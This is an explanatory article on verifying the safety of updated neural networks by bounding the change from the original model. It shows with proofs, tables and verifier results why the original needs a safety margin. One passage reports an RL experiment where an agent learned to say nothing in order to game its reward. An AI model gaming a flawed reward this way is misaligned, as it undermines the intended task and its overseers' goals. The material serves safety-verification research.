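# Why verifying only the change to an AI model requires a safety margin in the original model

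## Checking an updated model by checking only what changed

Change-based verification is a way to argue that an AI model is still safe after someone has modified it. The developer starts from the safety check of the earlier model, shows that the modification changed the model's outputs by no more than a stated amount, and infers that the modified model is also safe. This can save a great deal of time and money compared with repeating the whole check. The inference holds only if the earlier model passed its check with a safety margin, and a passing result alone does not show how large that margin was.

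The models here are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a text or an image into an output through many arithmetic steps. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. An update is any change to the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a general model better at legal drafting. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, either by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or by removing some weights (pruning). Merging combines the weights of several models into one. The original model is the one that someone checked before the update. Some sources call it the base model, though that term can also mean a model without safety training.

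### Why developers want to avoid a full check

Developers revise deployed models often, and many revisions have modest aims. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes to the "Instant" models in ChatGPT on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026, mostly to improve tone and style. OpenAI does not specify in these entries which revisions changed the weights.

Far more updating happens outside the companies that trained the models. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. Hugging Face, a website for sharing such models, hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Huang, Zhou and colleagues mapped 1.82 million of them as of June 2025 and found 0.54 million links between a model and one derived from it, for example by fine-tuning, quantization or merging. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives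 of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, by August 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's own count, which Fortune (2026) reported the same month, is above 300,000.

A thorough check of even one model takes weeks. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act, and it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. At the rate above, some 5,000 new Qwen derivatives would appear in that time. The Code does not call for such an evaluation of every hobbyist's derivative, but the figures illustrate how much faster derivatives appear than they could be thoroughly checked. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports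 that even for leading models, some outside testers now get days instead of the weeks they used to get.

Cost is the other obstacle. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents through standard tests, spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running each test eight times to get a statistically credible result would cost about $320,000. These benchmarks measure skill at tasks such as coding and web navigation, but developers would have to pay for the same long and variable runs in a safety test that runs a model as an agent. The article also cites Perlitz and colleagues, who found that developers who evaluate every saved version of a model during training may spend more on evaluation than on the initial training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) adds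 that a full recheck may take too long for the application, or may need training data that the developer can no longer access.

When the check is a mathematical proof, reusing an earlier proof can save most of the work. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) repeatedly fine-tuned a small network that steers a one-tenth-scale vehicle, and reused parts of the earlier proof for each new version. In four cases the new proof took between 4% and 38% of the original time, counting only the longest of several subproblems that can run in parallel. They note that in the worst case no part of the earlier proof can be reused, and the whole network needs a new one. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on compressed networks, observes that research on proving properties of neural networks typically treats the network as fixed, so most of it does not address updated models.

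### The terms, on one example

For example, a small classifier might screen each request to a chatbot. It gives the request two raw scores, called logits, one for "refuse" and one for "comply", and the system does whichever scores higher. On harmful requests, the classifier must score "refuse" above "comply".

A language model also produces logits, one for each word or word fragment that could come next. The system converts these scores to probabilities and samples the next word, which means picking it at random according to those probabilities. A higher score for refusing therefore makes refusal more likely but not certain. If refusing and complying are the only options and refusing scores 2 higher, the standard conversion gives refusing a probability of about 88%, so the system would still comply about 12% of the time. The classifier in the example always takes the higher score instead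 of sampling.

A safety property is a statement about outputs that should hold for every input in a stated set, and that set is the input domain. Cheng and Yan write such a property in the form

*for every x in D_in, f(x) is in D_out*

where *f* is the model, *D_in* is the input domain and *D_out* is the set of safe outputs. In the example, *D_in* is a set of harmful requests, and *D_out* contains every pair of scores in which "refuse" is the higher. A developer has to state the domain as carefully as the rule, because a property that covers the 1,000 requests in a test file is much weaker than one that covers every way of phrasing them. A mathematical guarantee for every case in the stated set is a certificate. Trying the model on a sample of a larger domain does not produce one.

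A property of this kind either holds for a model or does not. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation (2025)* questions this yes-or-no label because some actions may be only marginally unsafe while others carry severe risks. Safe outputs also differ in how far they are from violating the property. The margin, or slack, is this distance for the original model's output on a given input. For the classifier, it is the "refuse" score minus the "comply" score. The model refuses both a request with a margin of 4 and one with a margin of 0.1, so an evaluator needs the logits to tell them apart. Marginal compliance means satisfying the property with a margin near zero on at least some inputs.

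The last term is the change bound, an upper limit on how far the update can move the output on any input in the domain. A developer may prove this limit or estimate it. Developers usually estimate it by running both models on a sample of inputs and recording the largest difference. This estimate can be too low, because the update may have a larger effect on an input outside the sample.

### The three-step inference

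Developers already carry safety results from one model to another informally. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer, it referred readers to the safety document for o3, on the ground that the two use the same underlying model. For an update to the weights, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The original model was safe: it satisfied the property on every input in the domain.
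2. The update changed little: no output in the domain moved by more than the change bound.
3. Therefore the updated model is safe.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose the original classifier refuses the two requests below, and the update changes neither score by more than 0.2 on any request. The scores are invented.

| Request | "Refuse" score | "Comply" score | Margin | Worst case after the update |
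|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a poison, asked for openly | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 against 1.2: refuses |
| The same instructions, as part of a short story | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 against 2.2: complies |

The update is equally small in both rows, but it is harmless for the open request and may undo the refusal for the short story. The argument therefore also requires that, on every input in the domain, the original model's margin was larger than the most the update could reduce it. Passing the original check does not establish this, because a pass requires only a margin above zero. A small bound on the change does not establish it either, because a bound of 0.2 is well below a margin of 4 but exceeds a margin of 0.1.

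Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues find the same gap when they study changes to a model's weights. They define a safe update method as one whose result always stays within a chosen limit on the model's failures, whatever data the update uses. Because an update might use no data and change nothing, a safe method can exist only if the original model is already within the limit. Even then, the developer knows only that leaving the model unchanged is safe. To allow any other update, the developer has to find a region of weights around the original in which every model stays within the limit. Their limit applies to an average over a distribution of inputs, which is looser than requiring a property to hold on every input, but in both settings a pass guarantees only the model that was checked.

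The second premise needs its own evidence, because an update with a narrow purpose can have wider effects. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of responses, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI gave no figures, and a rise in flags does not prove that the model broke any particular safety property. Still, the incident means that an update's stated aim is a poor substitute for a bound on the change. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning support the same caution, as they show that such training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it.

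### Nearly the same, no worse, and safe

People who discuss updates often run together three claims that need different evidence.

A change bound is direct evidence that the updated model's outputs are close to the original's, but it gives no information about whether the original outputs were acceptable. Suppose the original classifier already complied with a harmful request in a rarely used language, with "comply" ahead by 2 points. If an update moves each score by at most 0.2, "comply" is still ahead by at least 1.6, so the updated classifier also complies.

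"The updated model is no worse" means that the updated model fails no more than the original did. This can be true even when the outputs are very different. An update that added 5 points to a classifier's "refuse" score on every request would change every output but cause no new failures on harmful requests, though it would also make the classifier refuse many harmless ones. The claim can also be true when both models are unsafe. If the original complied with 40 harmful requests out of 1,000 and the updated model also complies with 40, the updated model is no worse by that count. But they may be a different 40, which matters to anyone who relied on the original to refuse a particular request.

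"The updated model is safe" means that the property holds for that model on every input in the domain. This definition does not depend on the original model.

If the original model was safe, meaning it failed on no input in the domain, and the updated model fails on no more inputs than the original, then the updated model is safe too. This argument needs no margin, but the no-worse claim is hard to establish. Near-identical outputs are not enough, as the short-story request in the table shows. The developer has to either examine the updated model's decisions again, which gives up much of the saving, or know that the original's margins were large enough.

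The EU's Code of Practice contains a similar no-worse rule. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a "safe reference model" if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk in question to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except for minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk. A model that meets these conditions is exempt from independent external evaluation for that risk. The rule also applies to models that are not updates. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sister models at once, demonstrates the safety of one and applies similar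 mitigations to another.

The value of that exemption depends on the reference model. A model can qualify as a reference if a full risk assessment finds its risks acceptable. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Code's publication, provided that the developer knows it well enough and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything the dependent model was exempted from. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in the comparison, to allow for measurement error and missing information about the reference model. This margin covers uncertainty about how the two models compare, so a developer could fully meet the requirement with a reference model whose own risks were only just acceptable.

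## Why a bounded change needs a margin in the original model

Every margin in the original model must exceed the largest reduction the update could cause. This requirement is easy to justify, and no weaker one is enough when the bound on the change is the only evidence about the update.

### The condition and its proof

Write *m(x)* for the original model's margin on input *x*, and *m′(x)* for the updated model's margin on the same input. A margin of zero or less counts as a violation. Suppose the update moves the margin on *x* by at most *e(x)*, in either direction. Then:

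*If m(x) > e(x) for every x in the input domain, the updated model satisfies the property on every x in the domain.*

The proof takes one line. The updated margin cannot be lower than the original margin minus the largest possible change, so

*m′(x) ≥ m(x) − e(x) > 0.*

This argument applies to any model and any update, provided the developer has a valid bound on the change. Some verification tools compute this bound from the outputs of the original and updated networks, and other methods derive it from the distance between their weights.

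The bound can differ from one input to another. Fine-tuning on legal documents may change a model's answers about contracts a lot and its answers about chemistry very little, so a small margin on chemistry questions may be enough. Often the developer has only one number, the largest change anywhere in the domain. In that case, the inference works only if the margin on every input is larger than that number.

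### Why a smaller margin is not enough

Suppose the condition fails at a single input *z*, so that *m(z) ≤ e(z)*. An update that lowers the margin on *z* by exactly *e(z)* and changes nothing else stays within the change bound on every input, but the new margin on *z* is *m(z) − e(z)*, which is zero or less. The updated model therefore violates the property on *z*, so the claim that the property holds for every input is false.

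An update to a neural network can rarely change its output on one input and nowhere else, but changing two numbers in a classifier that screens requests to a chatbot can do the same damage. The last layer of such a classifier usually adds a fixed number, the bias, to each score. Suppose someone lowers the bias for "refuse" by *t* and raises the bias for "comply" by *t*. Every score on every request then moves by exactly *t*, so the update respects a bound of *t* per score. But the classifier now complies with every harmful request whose margin was below 2*t*.

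Engineers who check physical systems have used the same condition since at least 2009. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) study signals, which are quantities that vary over time, such as a voltage in a circuit. They state requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens and when. For example, one requirement is that whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. They plot two signals that meet this requirement, but one only "barely" does, and a little added noise makes it fail.

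They measure the difference with a robustness degree, the distance from a signal to the nearest signal that violates the requirement. If the degree is ε, every signal closer than ε also meets the requirement. So if disturbances move a system's signal by at most δ, and ε is larger than δ, the disturbed system still complies. If δ is larger than ε, some signal within δ violates the requirement, because a violating signal lies at distance ε or just beyond it. At a degree of zero, an arbitrarily small disturbance can change whether the signal meets the requirement. Comparing ε with δ gives the same condition as for updated models, with signals in place of model outputs.

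The exact robustness degree is hard to compute, so Fainekos and Pappas also give a recursive estimate that is never too high. In one of their examples, the true degree is 2 and the estimate is 1. In another, the requirement holds for every possible signal, so the true degree is infinite, but the estimate is 0. If we underestimate the robustness degree, or the margin in a neural network, we may fail to certify a safe system, but we will never certify an unsafe one as a result.

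In temporal logic, when two requirements must both hold, their combined robustness is the smaller of their individual robustness values, as *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) sets out. If a model must both refuse poison recipes and keep personal data private, the smaller of the two margins therefore limits how large an update the developer can accept, provided that both margins use the same scale.

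### Why the margin must be twice the change in each score

Developers often bound the change in each score, not in the margin. The margin is the difference between two scores, so it can change by up to twice that bound.

*FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on correct but fragile predictions, gives the argument for a classifier with any number of classes. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If no score moves by more than *t*, the correct class's score falls by at most *t*. Each competing score rises by at most *t*, so the highest of them also rises by at most *t*, even if a different class now has it. The margin therefore falls by at most 2*t*.

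Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this result margin stability in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*. They verify a pruned network, which is smaller and takes less computation to check, and use margin stability to transfer the certificate to the full network it came from. Checking an update goes the other way, from the original network to the changed one, but the same argument applies because a bound on the difference between two networks doesn't depend on which came first.

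The property here is that a classifier gives the correct answer for an input and for every slightly altered version of it. Let τ be the largest difference in any score between the two networks on those inputs. If the pruned network's smallest margin is above 2τ, the full network has the property too. If the smallest margin is −2τ or lower, the full network lacks it. Between those values the comparison is inconclusive, and someone has to examine the full network directly.

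Developers can easily overlook that the margin must be more than twice the largest change to any one score. Suppose the request classifier scores "refuse" at 2.3 and "comply" at 2.0, and an update moves each score by at most 0.2. The margin of 0.3 is larger than 0.2, but the update could lower "refuse" to 2.1 and raise "comply" to 2.2, and the classifier would then choose "comply". The margin has to be above 0.4 to guarantee that the classifier still refuses.

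The factor of two cannot be reduced without more information about the update. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, proves that the smallest change per score that can produce a tie is exactly half the margin. The change to the two biases reaches this limit. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) applies the result in reverse to text classifiers whose scores vary slightly with running conditions. If a label changes, the original margin was at most twice the largest change in a score.

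Some properties do not need the doubling. If a filter blocks every message whose harm score is above a fixed threshold, only one score matters, so a margin above *t* is enough. The doubling is also unnecessary when the developer directly bounds the change in the difference between the two scores. This can help a great deal because scores often move together. For example, if an update raises both the "refuse" and "comply" scores by 3 points on some request, the margin between them stays the same.

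### Updates that are safe without a margin

A bound on the change can establish the property by itself only if the original model's margin exceeds the bound on every input. Without that margin, the updated model may still be safe, but the bound alone is not enough to establish this. For example, an update that adds 5 points to every "refuse" score is harmless to earlier refusals, however small their margins. But a developer who knows only that no score moved by more than 5 points cannot distinguish this update from one that subtracts 5 points. Other evidence, such as a new check of the updated model, can establish the property without any margin.

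*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) describes a real update that made a model's outputs safer. The researchers gave VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight reasoning model, additional safety training with a method that keeps pulling the weights back towards their starting values. Another AI model judged eight responses to each of 200 test prompts, and the share it rated unsafe fell from 15.4% to 9.9%.

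Latif and colleagues had to test the updated model to learn that its rate of unsafe responses had fallen. The pull towards the starting weights could not have shown this. They describe its guarantee as a statement about closeness to the starting model, "not a safety certificate", because under certain assumptions it limits how much the rate can change, whether the change is an improvement or a deterioration.

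A developer who knows something about the direction of the change can use a signed bound, which counts only movement towards a violation. Let *d(x)* be the most that the margin on *x* can fall. The property still holds after the change if *m(x) > d(x)* for every *x*, however much the margin might rise.

A signed bound can require a much smaller margin than an unsigned one. Suppose an update can raise the "refuse" score by up to 5 points but lower it by at most 0.1, and can lower the "comply" score by up to 5 points but raise it by at most 0.1. An unsigned bound must allow for a change of 5 points in each score, so it requires a margin above 10, while the signed bound requires a margin above 0.2. If the developer can prove the no-worse claim for each input separately, meaning that the margin does not fall on any input, then *d(x)* is zero and any positive margin is enough.

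Signed bounds need stronger evidence, however, because the developer has to show that the limit on harmful movement holds for every input in the domain, including those the update was not designed to affect. An update that makes a model refuse more often on safety-test prompts may make it refuse less often in another language, and the developer could not detect this from the average change on the test prompts.

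### An example where the average is misleading

Suppose a model's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and its margin on input *x* is

*m(x) = |x − 0.5| + 0.05.*

The margin is 0.55 at both ends of the range and falls in a straight line to 0.05 in the middle. The model satisfies the property on every input, with an average margin of 0.30.

Now suppose an update can change the margin by at most 0.1. The average margin is 0.3, but the guarantee covers only inputs whose original margin, *|x − 0.5| + 0.05*, is above 0.1. This excludes inputs from 0.45 to 0.55, the middle tenth of the range. An update that lowers every margin by 0.1 would stay within the bound but violate the property throughout that interval, with a margin of −0.05 at the midpoint.

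| Most the margin can change | Inputs without a guarantee | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | none | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 30% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 50% |

When the possible change equals the average margin, half the inputs have no guarantee. If the bound of 0.1 applied to each of two scores instead of to the margin, the margin could change by 0.2, and 30% of inputs would have no guarantee.

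The updated model may still satisfy the property on inputs without a guarantee. For example, an update that raised every margin by 0.1 would meet the same bound and cause no failures. The guarantee still holds for the other nine-tenths of the range, because the condition applies to each input separately. But the developer can no longer claim that the property holds on the whole domain.

### When the model samples its outputs

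Because a language model samples its words, it is better to define its safety property as a limit *L* on the probability of failure on each input. If the original model fails on input *x* with probability *p(x)*, its margin on that input is *L − p(x)*.

A suitable measure of change is the total variation distance. To find it, one compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible set of outputs, and takes the largest difference. The unsafe outputs are one such set, so the probability of failure cannot rise by more than this distance. Writing *TV(x)* for the distance on input *x*, the condition is

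*p(x) + TV(x) < L for every x in the input domain.*

Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the original model fails 0.02% of the time on some request. The update can then have a total variation distance of just under 0.08% on that request. A distance of 1% is ten times the limit. The failure rate can rise by the full distance, *TV(x)*, which happens when the update moves that much probability from safe replies to unsafe ones.

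*ThinkSafe* (2026) proves that the same bound applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as a judge's rating of how harmful a reply is. The bound has no factor of two because the property concerns the probability of a single set of outputs. The factor is needed when a decision depends on which of two probabilities is larger. *Same Text, Different Prediction* gives the rule that a label can change only if the gap between the top two probabilities is at most twice the total variation distance.

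Developers who train language models more often limit the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an output to the old model's, averaged over the new model's outputs. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The total variation distance is always at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. For a divergence of 0.1 nats, this bound allows the failure rate to rise by up to 22 percentage points.

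For rare failures a sharper calculation is available. Sort all outputs into two outcomes, failure and no failure. Grouping outputs in this way can never increase the KL divergence. If the old failure probability is *p* and the new one is *q*, then

*q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(new from old).*

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this formula for a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem, but it also applies to a model's chance of doing harm. If the original failure rate is one in a million and the divergence is limited to 0.1 nats, the highest possible failure rate after the update is just under 1.2%, roughly 12,000 times the original. At *q* = 0.012, the first term is 0.012 × ln(12,000), or about 0.113, and the second is about −0.012, so the sum is 0.101, slightly over the limit. An update can reach the maximum by multiplying the probability of every unsafe output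 by the same factor and scaling down the safe ones proportionally so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

| Original failure rate | Highest possible rate after a change of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.7% |

Reducing the original model's failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the worst-case rate after the change only from 1.2% to 0.7%. A very low original failure rate is therefore poor protection against a change of this size. To keep a one-in-a-million failure rate from rising above one in 100,000, the developer would have to hold the divergence to about 0.000014 nats.

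The same formula gives a margin in nats, which is the smallest divergence that raises the failure rate to the limit. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses it to calculate how much change would reverse a model's preference between two options. By that formula, lowering the rate at which a model picks an option to 50% takes a change of at least 0.5 nats if the rate starts at 90%, and at least 1.6 nats if it starts at 99%.

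The bound depends on which model's outputs the developer averages over. If the developer had used the old model's outputs instead, a divergence of 0.1 nats would allow the probability of the one-in-a-million failure to rise to about 9.5%. The old model almost never produces the failure, so it would have almost no weight in the average.

It also matters whether the limit applies to a whole reply or to each token, the word or word fragment the model generates at each step. The divergence for a reply is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) derives for models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.1 nats per token therefore allows up to 20 nats over 200 tokens. Raising the probability of a 200-token reply from one in a million to certainty takes only about 13.8 nats. If each token contributes equally to the reply's improbability, an update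 could do this with about 0.07 nats at each token, which is within the limit.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how training can use such an allowance. They trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open-weight language model, to play a teacher in a text conversation, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of up to 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance early, when it switched to silence, and very little more to stay silent.

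This experiment is relevant to how seriously to take the worst case. A random update would be unlikely to put all of its permitted change into one rare behaviour. Training does so if the behaviour earns reward, and a flawed reward may favour a behaviour that nobody wants. Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation as a limit on training, because an output the original model cannot produce stays impossible under any finite KL divergence, whereas a total variation distance of 1% would let it appear 1% of the time.

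A bound on either measure holds only for the inputs on which it was established. In one comparison run, Latif and colleagues penalised KL divergence while the model had a safety instruction in its prompt. They point out that the penalty gives no bound for ordinary chat, where the instruction is absent.

### Random changes to the weights

If the changes to the weights are random and independent of each other, the developer can replace the certain guarantee with a probabilistic one. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind as part of showing that adding noise to a network does not make it easier to verify. The argument needs networks whose correct verdict, safe or unsafe, stays the same after the noise is added, so the networks must have a margin.

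The network has a single output, which must not exceed a threshold on any input in the domain. Γ is the margin, meaning the distance between the network's highest output and the threshold. Each weight receives independent random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each weight also has an influence, which is the most that the output can move per unit of change in that weight. Let *C* be the sum of the influences and *D²* the sum of their squares. Leaving out a small correction for rounding, the theorem says that if Γ is larger than 0.8σ*C*, then

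*probability that the verdict changes ≤ exp(−(Γ/σ − 0.8C)² / (2D²)).*

The average total movement is approximately 0.8σ*C*, adding up the size of each weight's contribution regardless of sign. The theorem gives a guarantee only when the margin exceeds this average, and its bound on the chance of a changed verdict then falls quickly as the margin grows. For 100 weights, each with an influence of 1, and noise of 0.01, the average total movement is 0.8. The chance of a changed verdict is at most 13.5% with a margin of 1.0 and at most 0.034% with a margin of 1.2. With a margin of 0.7, there is no guarantee. These figures are cautious because the theorem does not account for changes that cancel each other out.

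Soltanalian also tested networks built from 1 to 128 copies of the same block, measuring the noise level at which the bound still guaranteed the verdict in half of the random trials. When the margin grew with the number of blocks, this level fell only from 0.00115 for one block to 0.00113 for 128. When the margin was fixed at one-sixth, it fell from 0.00115 to 0.0000085. A margin that is adequate for a small network can therefore be far too small for a large one, even when the noise in each weight is the same.

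The theorem does not extend to fine-tuning, because training moves weights together towards whatever lowers the training loss or raises the reward. A developer who cannot show that a change is close to independent noise has to use the worst-case condition.

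## How verification tools reuse a proof about the original network

To use the margin condition, a developer needs a proven limit on how far the update can move the outputs. Since 2020, researchers have built tools that compute such a limit for small networks, and other tools that reuse parts of an old safety proof for new weights. Both approaches need slack, either in the original network's outputs or in the old proof. Incremental verifiers don't need this slack because they prove the property again on the updated network, using the old proof only as a guide.

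### Following the difference layer by layer

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights and adds the results, and in many networks a step called ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero. A verification tool can apply these steps to a range of inputs and compute a range that is certain to contain every output.

Computing the output ranges of two networks separately gives a loose bound on the difference between them. Suppose the original computes 2.1*x* and the updated network computes 2*x*, for *x* between −1 and 1. The outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so subtracting one range from the other gives a maximum difference of 4.1. This would require *x* to be 1 in one network and −1 in the other. When both networks receive the same *x*, the difference is at most 0.1.

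Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, removed much of this error by pairing each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and tracking the difference between the two. They call this differential verification. For each connection between neurons, the rule is

*new difference = updated weight × difference so far + change in weight × original value*

In one example, the update rounds every weight to a whole number. A neuron that computed 1.9*x₁* − 2.1*x₂* now computes 2*x₁* − 2*x₂*, with *x₁* between 4 and 6 and *x₂* between 1 and 5. Both networks receive the same inputs, so the neuron's total changes by 0.1*x₁* + 0.1*x₂*, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1. After the ReLU, the difference lies between 0 and 1.1, because both versions of the neuron output zero when both totals are negative. Tracking the difference through to the last layer gives an output difference between −0.53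 and 6.81. Computing each network's output range separately and then subtracting gives a wider range, from −25.76 to 22.93.

If the final bound is still too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region and repeats the calculation on each part. It stops when it has proved, for every input *x* in the region, that

*|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε*

where *f* is the original network, *f′* is the updated one and ε is a tolerance that the user chooses.

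Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks that give collision-avoidance advice to pilots, read handwritten digits or recognise a person's activity from phone sensors. The networks had 300 to 4,096 hidden neurons, and the update stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while the two general verifiers they compared it with each proved at most 413. On the largest network, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties in which every pixel could vary by up to 3 grey levels out of 255.

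*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) computes tighter bounds than ReluDiff on the same networks and runs up to 1,000 times faster. When ReluDiff reaches a ReLU, it often has to replace a formula in terms of the inputs with a fixed range, which discards information about how the values vary together. NeuroDiff keeps more of this information by using sloping bounds, and it introduces new variables for some hidden neurons so that later errors can partly cancel.

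The bound still depends heavily on the size of the input region. On the largest digit network, with the same weights and update, NeuroDiff's average bound after a single pass was 0.20 when each pixel could vary by 3 grey levels and 1.30 when it could vary by 8. A developer who wants a guarantee over a larger region may therefore need a larger margin, partly because the tool's estimate is looser there.

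### Why a small difference is not yet a safety result

As a basic test, Paulsen and colleagues used ReluDiff to compare a network with an exact copy of itself. It proved in under a second that the outputs differ by less than any chosen ε. It would prove the same for two copies of a network that steers aircraft into each other, because it checks only how much the outputs differ, not whether they are safe.

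To reach a safety result, the developer also needs a proof that the original's choices are safe and a margin of at least 2ε. For the tolerances in the ReluDiff experiments, the required margins are:

| Task | Typical range of scores | Tolerance ε | Margin needed to keep the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to pilots | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits | −10 to 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Human activity | −20 to 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

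For the first two tasks, the best option has to lead by a tenth of the whole range on every input. Paulsen and Wang considered a tolerance of 0.05 too generous for the aircraft networks and also tried 0.01, which would lower the required margin to 0.02. On one property, NeuroDiff proved the 0.05 tolerance for all 45 networks in about 9 minutes, but it proved the 0.01 tolerance for only 41, and the whole run took over 3 hours.

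ReluDiff's experiments checked the tolerance only for the score of the target label, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) reports that NeuroDiff's code likewise checks a single score, usually that of the predicted class. A competing score could rise by more than ε without contradicting such a proof, so the margin argument also requires the developer to establish the bound for every score that could overtake the winner.

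### VeryDiff and the original's confidence

Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, a tool that replaces ranges with zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus several terms, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. For example, the values from 0 to 1 are 0.5 + 0.5*a*, with *a* between −1 and 1. If two neurons depend on the same input, their formulas share *a*, so the tool can track how they vary together. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third, the differential zonotope, for the difference between them.

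The third, differential zonotope helps most at a ReLU. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) illustrates this with two identical copies of a small network. One neuron's total can range from −1 to 1, so the tool can only approximate its ReLU and adds a separate error term of up to 0.5 in each copy. Subtracting the two results allows a difference of up to 1. The differential zonotope records that the totals were equal before the ReLU, so the difference between the outputs must be zero.

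VeryDiff can test two kinds of equivalence. The first, which ReluDiff also proves, requires the two networks' outputs to differ by no more than a tolerance ε. The second, Top-1 equivalence, requires both networks to give their highest score to the same class. Either can hold without the other. For example, some pairs of networks stay within the tolerance but choose different classes because the original's two highest scores were too close.

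If the original network always chooses a safe class, a proof of Top-1 equivalence is enough to show that the updated network does too, whatever the margin. But bounding the difference between the networks' outputs does not help to prove Top-1 equivalence. On pruned digit networks, Teuber and colleagues proved the ε tolerance in 352 cases when they used differential zonotopes to bound the difference, and in 23 cases without them. They proved Top-1 equivalence in 885 cases with differential zonotopes and 895 without, because the extra calculation used up time.

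They trace this to the missing margin. Top-1 equivalence covers inputs on which the original network's top class barely leads. If the update might reduce that lead at all, the bound cannot rule out a change of class. This would be true of any method that bounds the difference, however it represents the values.

Their solution is to put the original's confidence into the property. Confidence here is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. The new property, δ-Top-1 equivalence, requires the updated network to choose the same class wherever the original's confidence is at least δ. A confidence of δ guarantees a lead over every other class of at least

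*ln(δ / (1 − δ))*

The original model's guaranteed lead is zero at 50% confidence, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. If an update can lower any lead by at most 1.5, it cannot change the model's choice on any input where the original is at least 90% confident, and a lead of at least 0.7 remains. VeryDiff combines all three zonotopes in a more precise calculation, but it relies on the same margin.

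In the earlier example of a classifier that screens requests, the openly worded request for a poison had a margin of 4.0, which corresponds to about 98% confidence. The short-story version had a margin of 0.1, or about 52%. A proof at δ = 90% would cover the first request but not the second, which is the one at risk.

Teuber and colleagues tested the property on networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider. They removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and trained the networks further. Out of 1,600 combinations of network, input region and confidence threshold, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77, and α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, did so in 18. In 1,427 combinations, VeryDiff found an input on which the original met the threshold and the pruned network chose a different class.

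That failure rate is high partly because the updates were drastic. Removing 30% of the neurons from the smallest network cut its accuracy from 75% to 46%, even after further training. Still, the failures show that the original network's confidence offers no protection when the change is large enough.

### From two networks to two inputs

Athavale and colleagues use differential zonotopes to compare one network's outputs on two nearby inputs instead of comparing two versions of a network. They want to prove global robustness, meaning that a small change to any input in a large region leaves the chosen class the same.

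Without a margin, no classifier that uses more than one class can always give nearby inputs the same class, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. The researchers therefore require a nearby input to get the same class only when the classifier's confidence on the original input is above a threshold. They also define a weaker version that applies only when confidence on both inputs is above the threshold, since a system could send low-confidence cases to a person.

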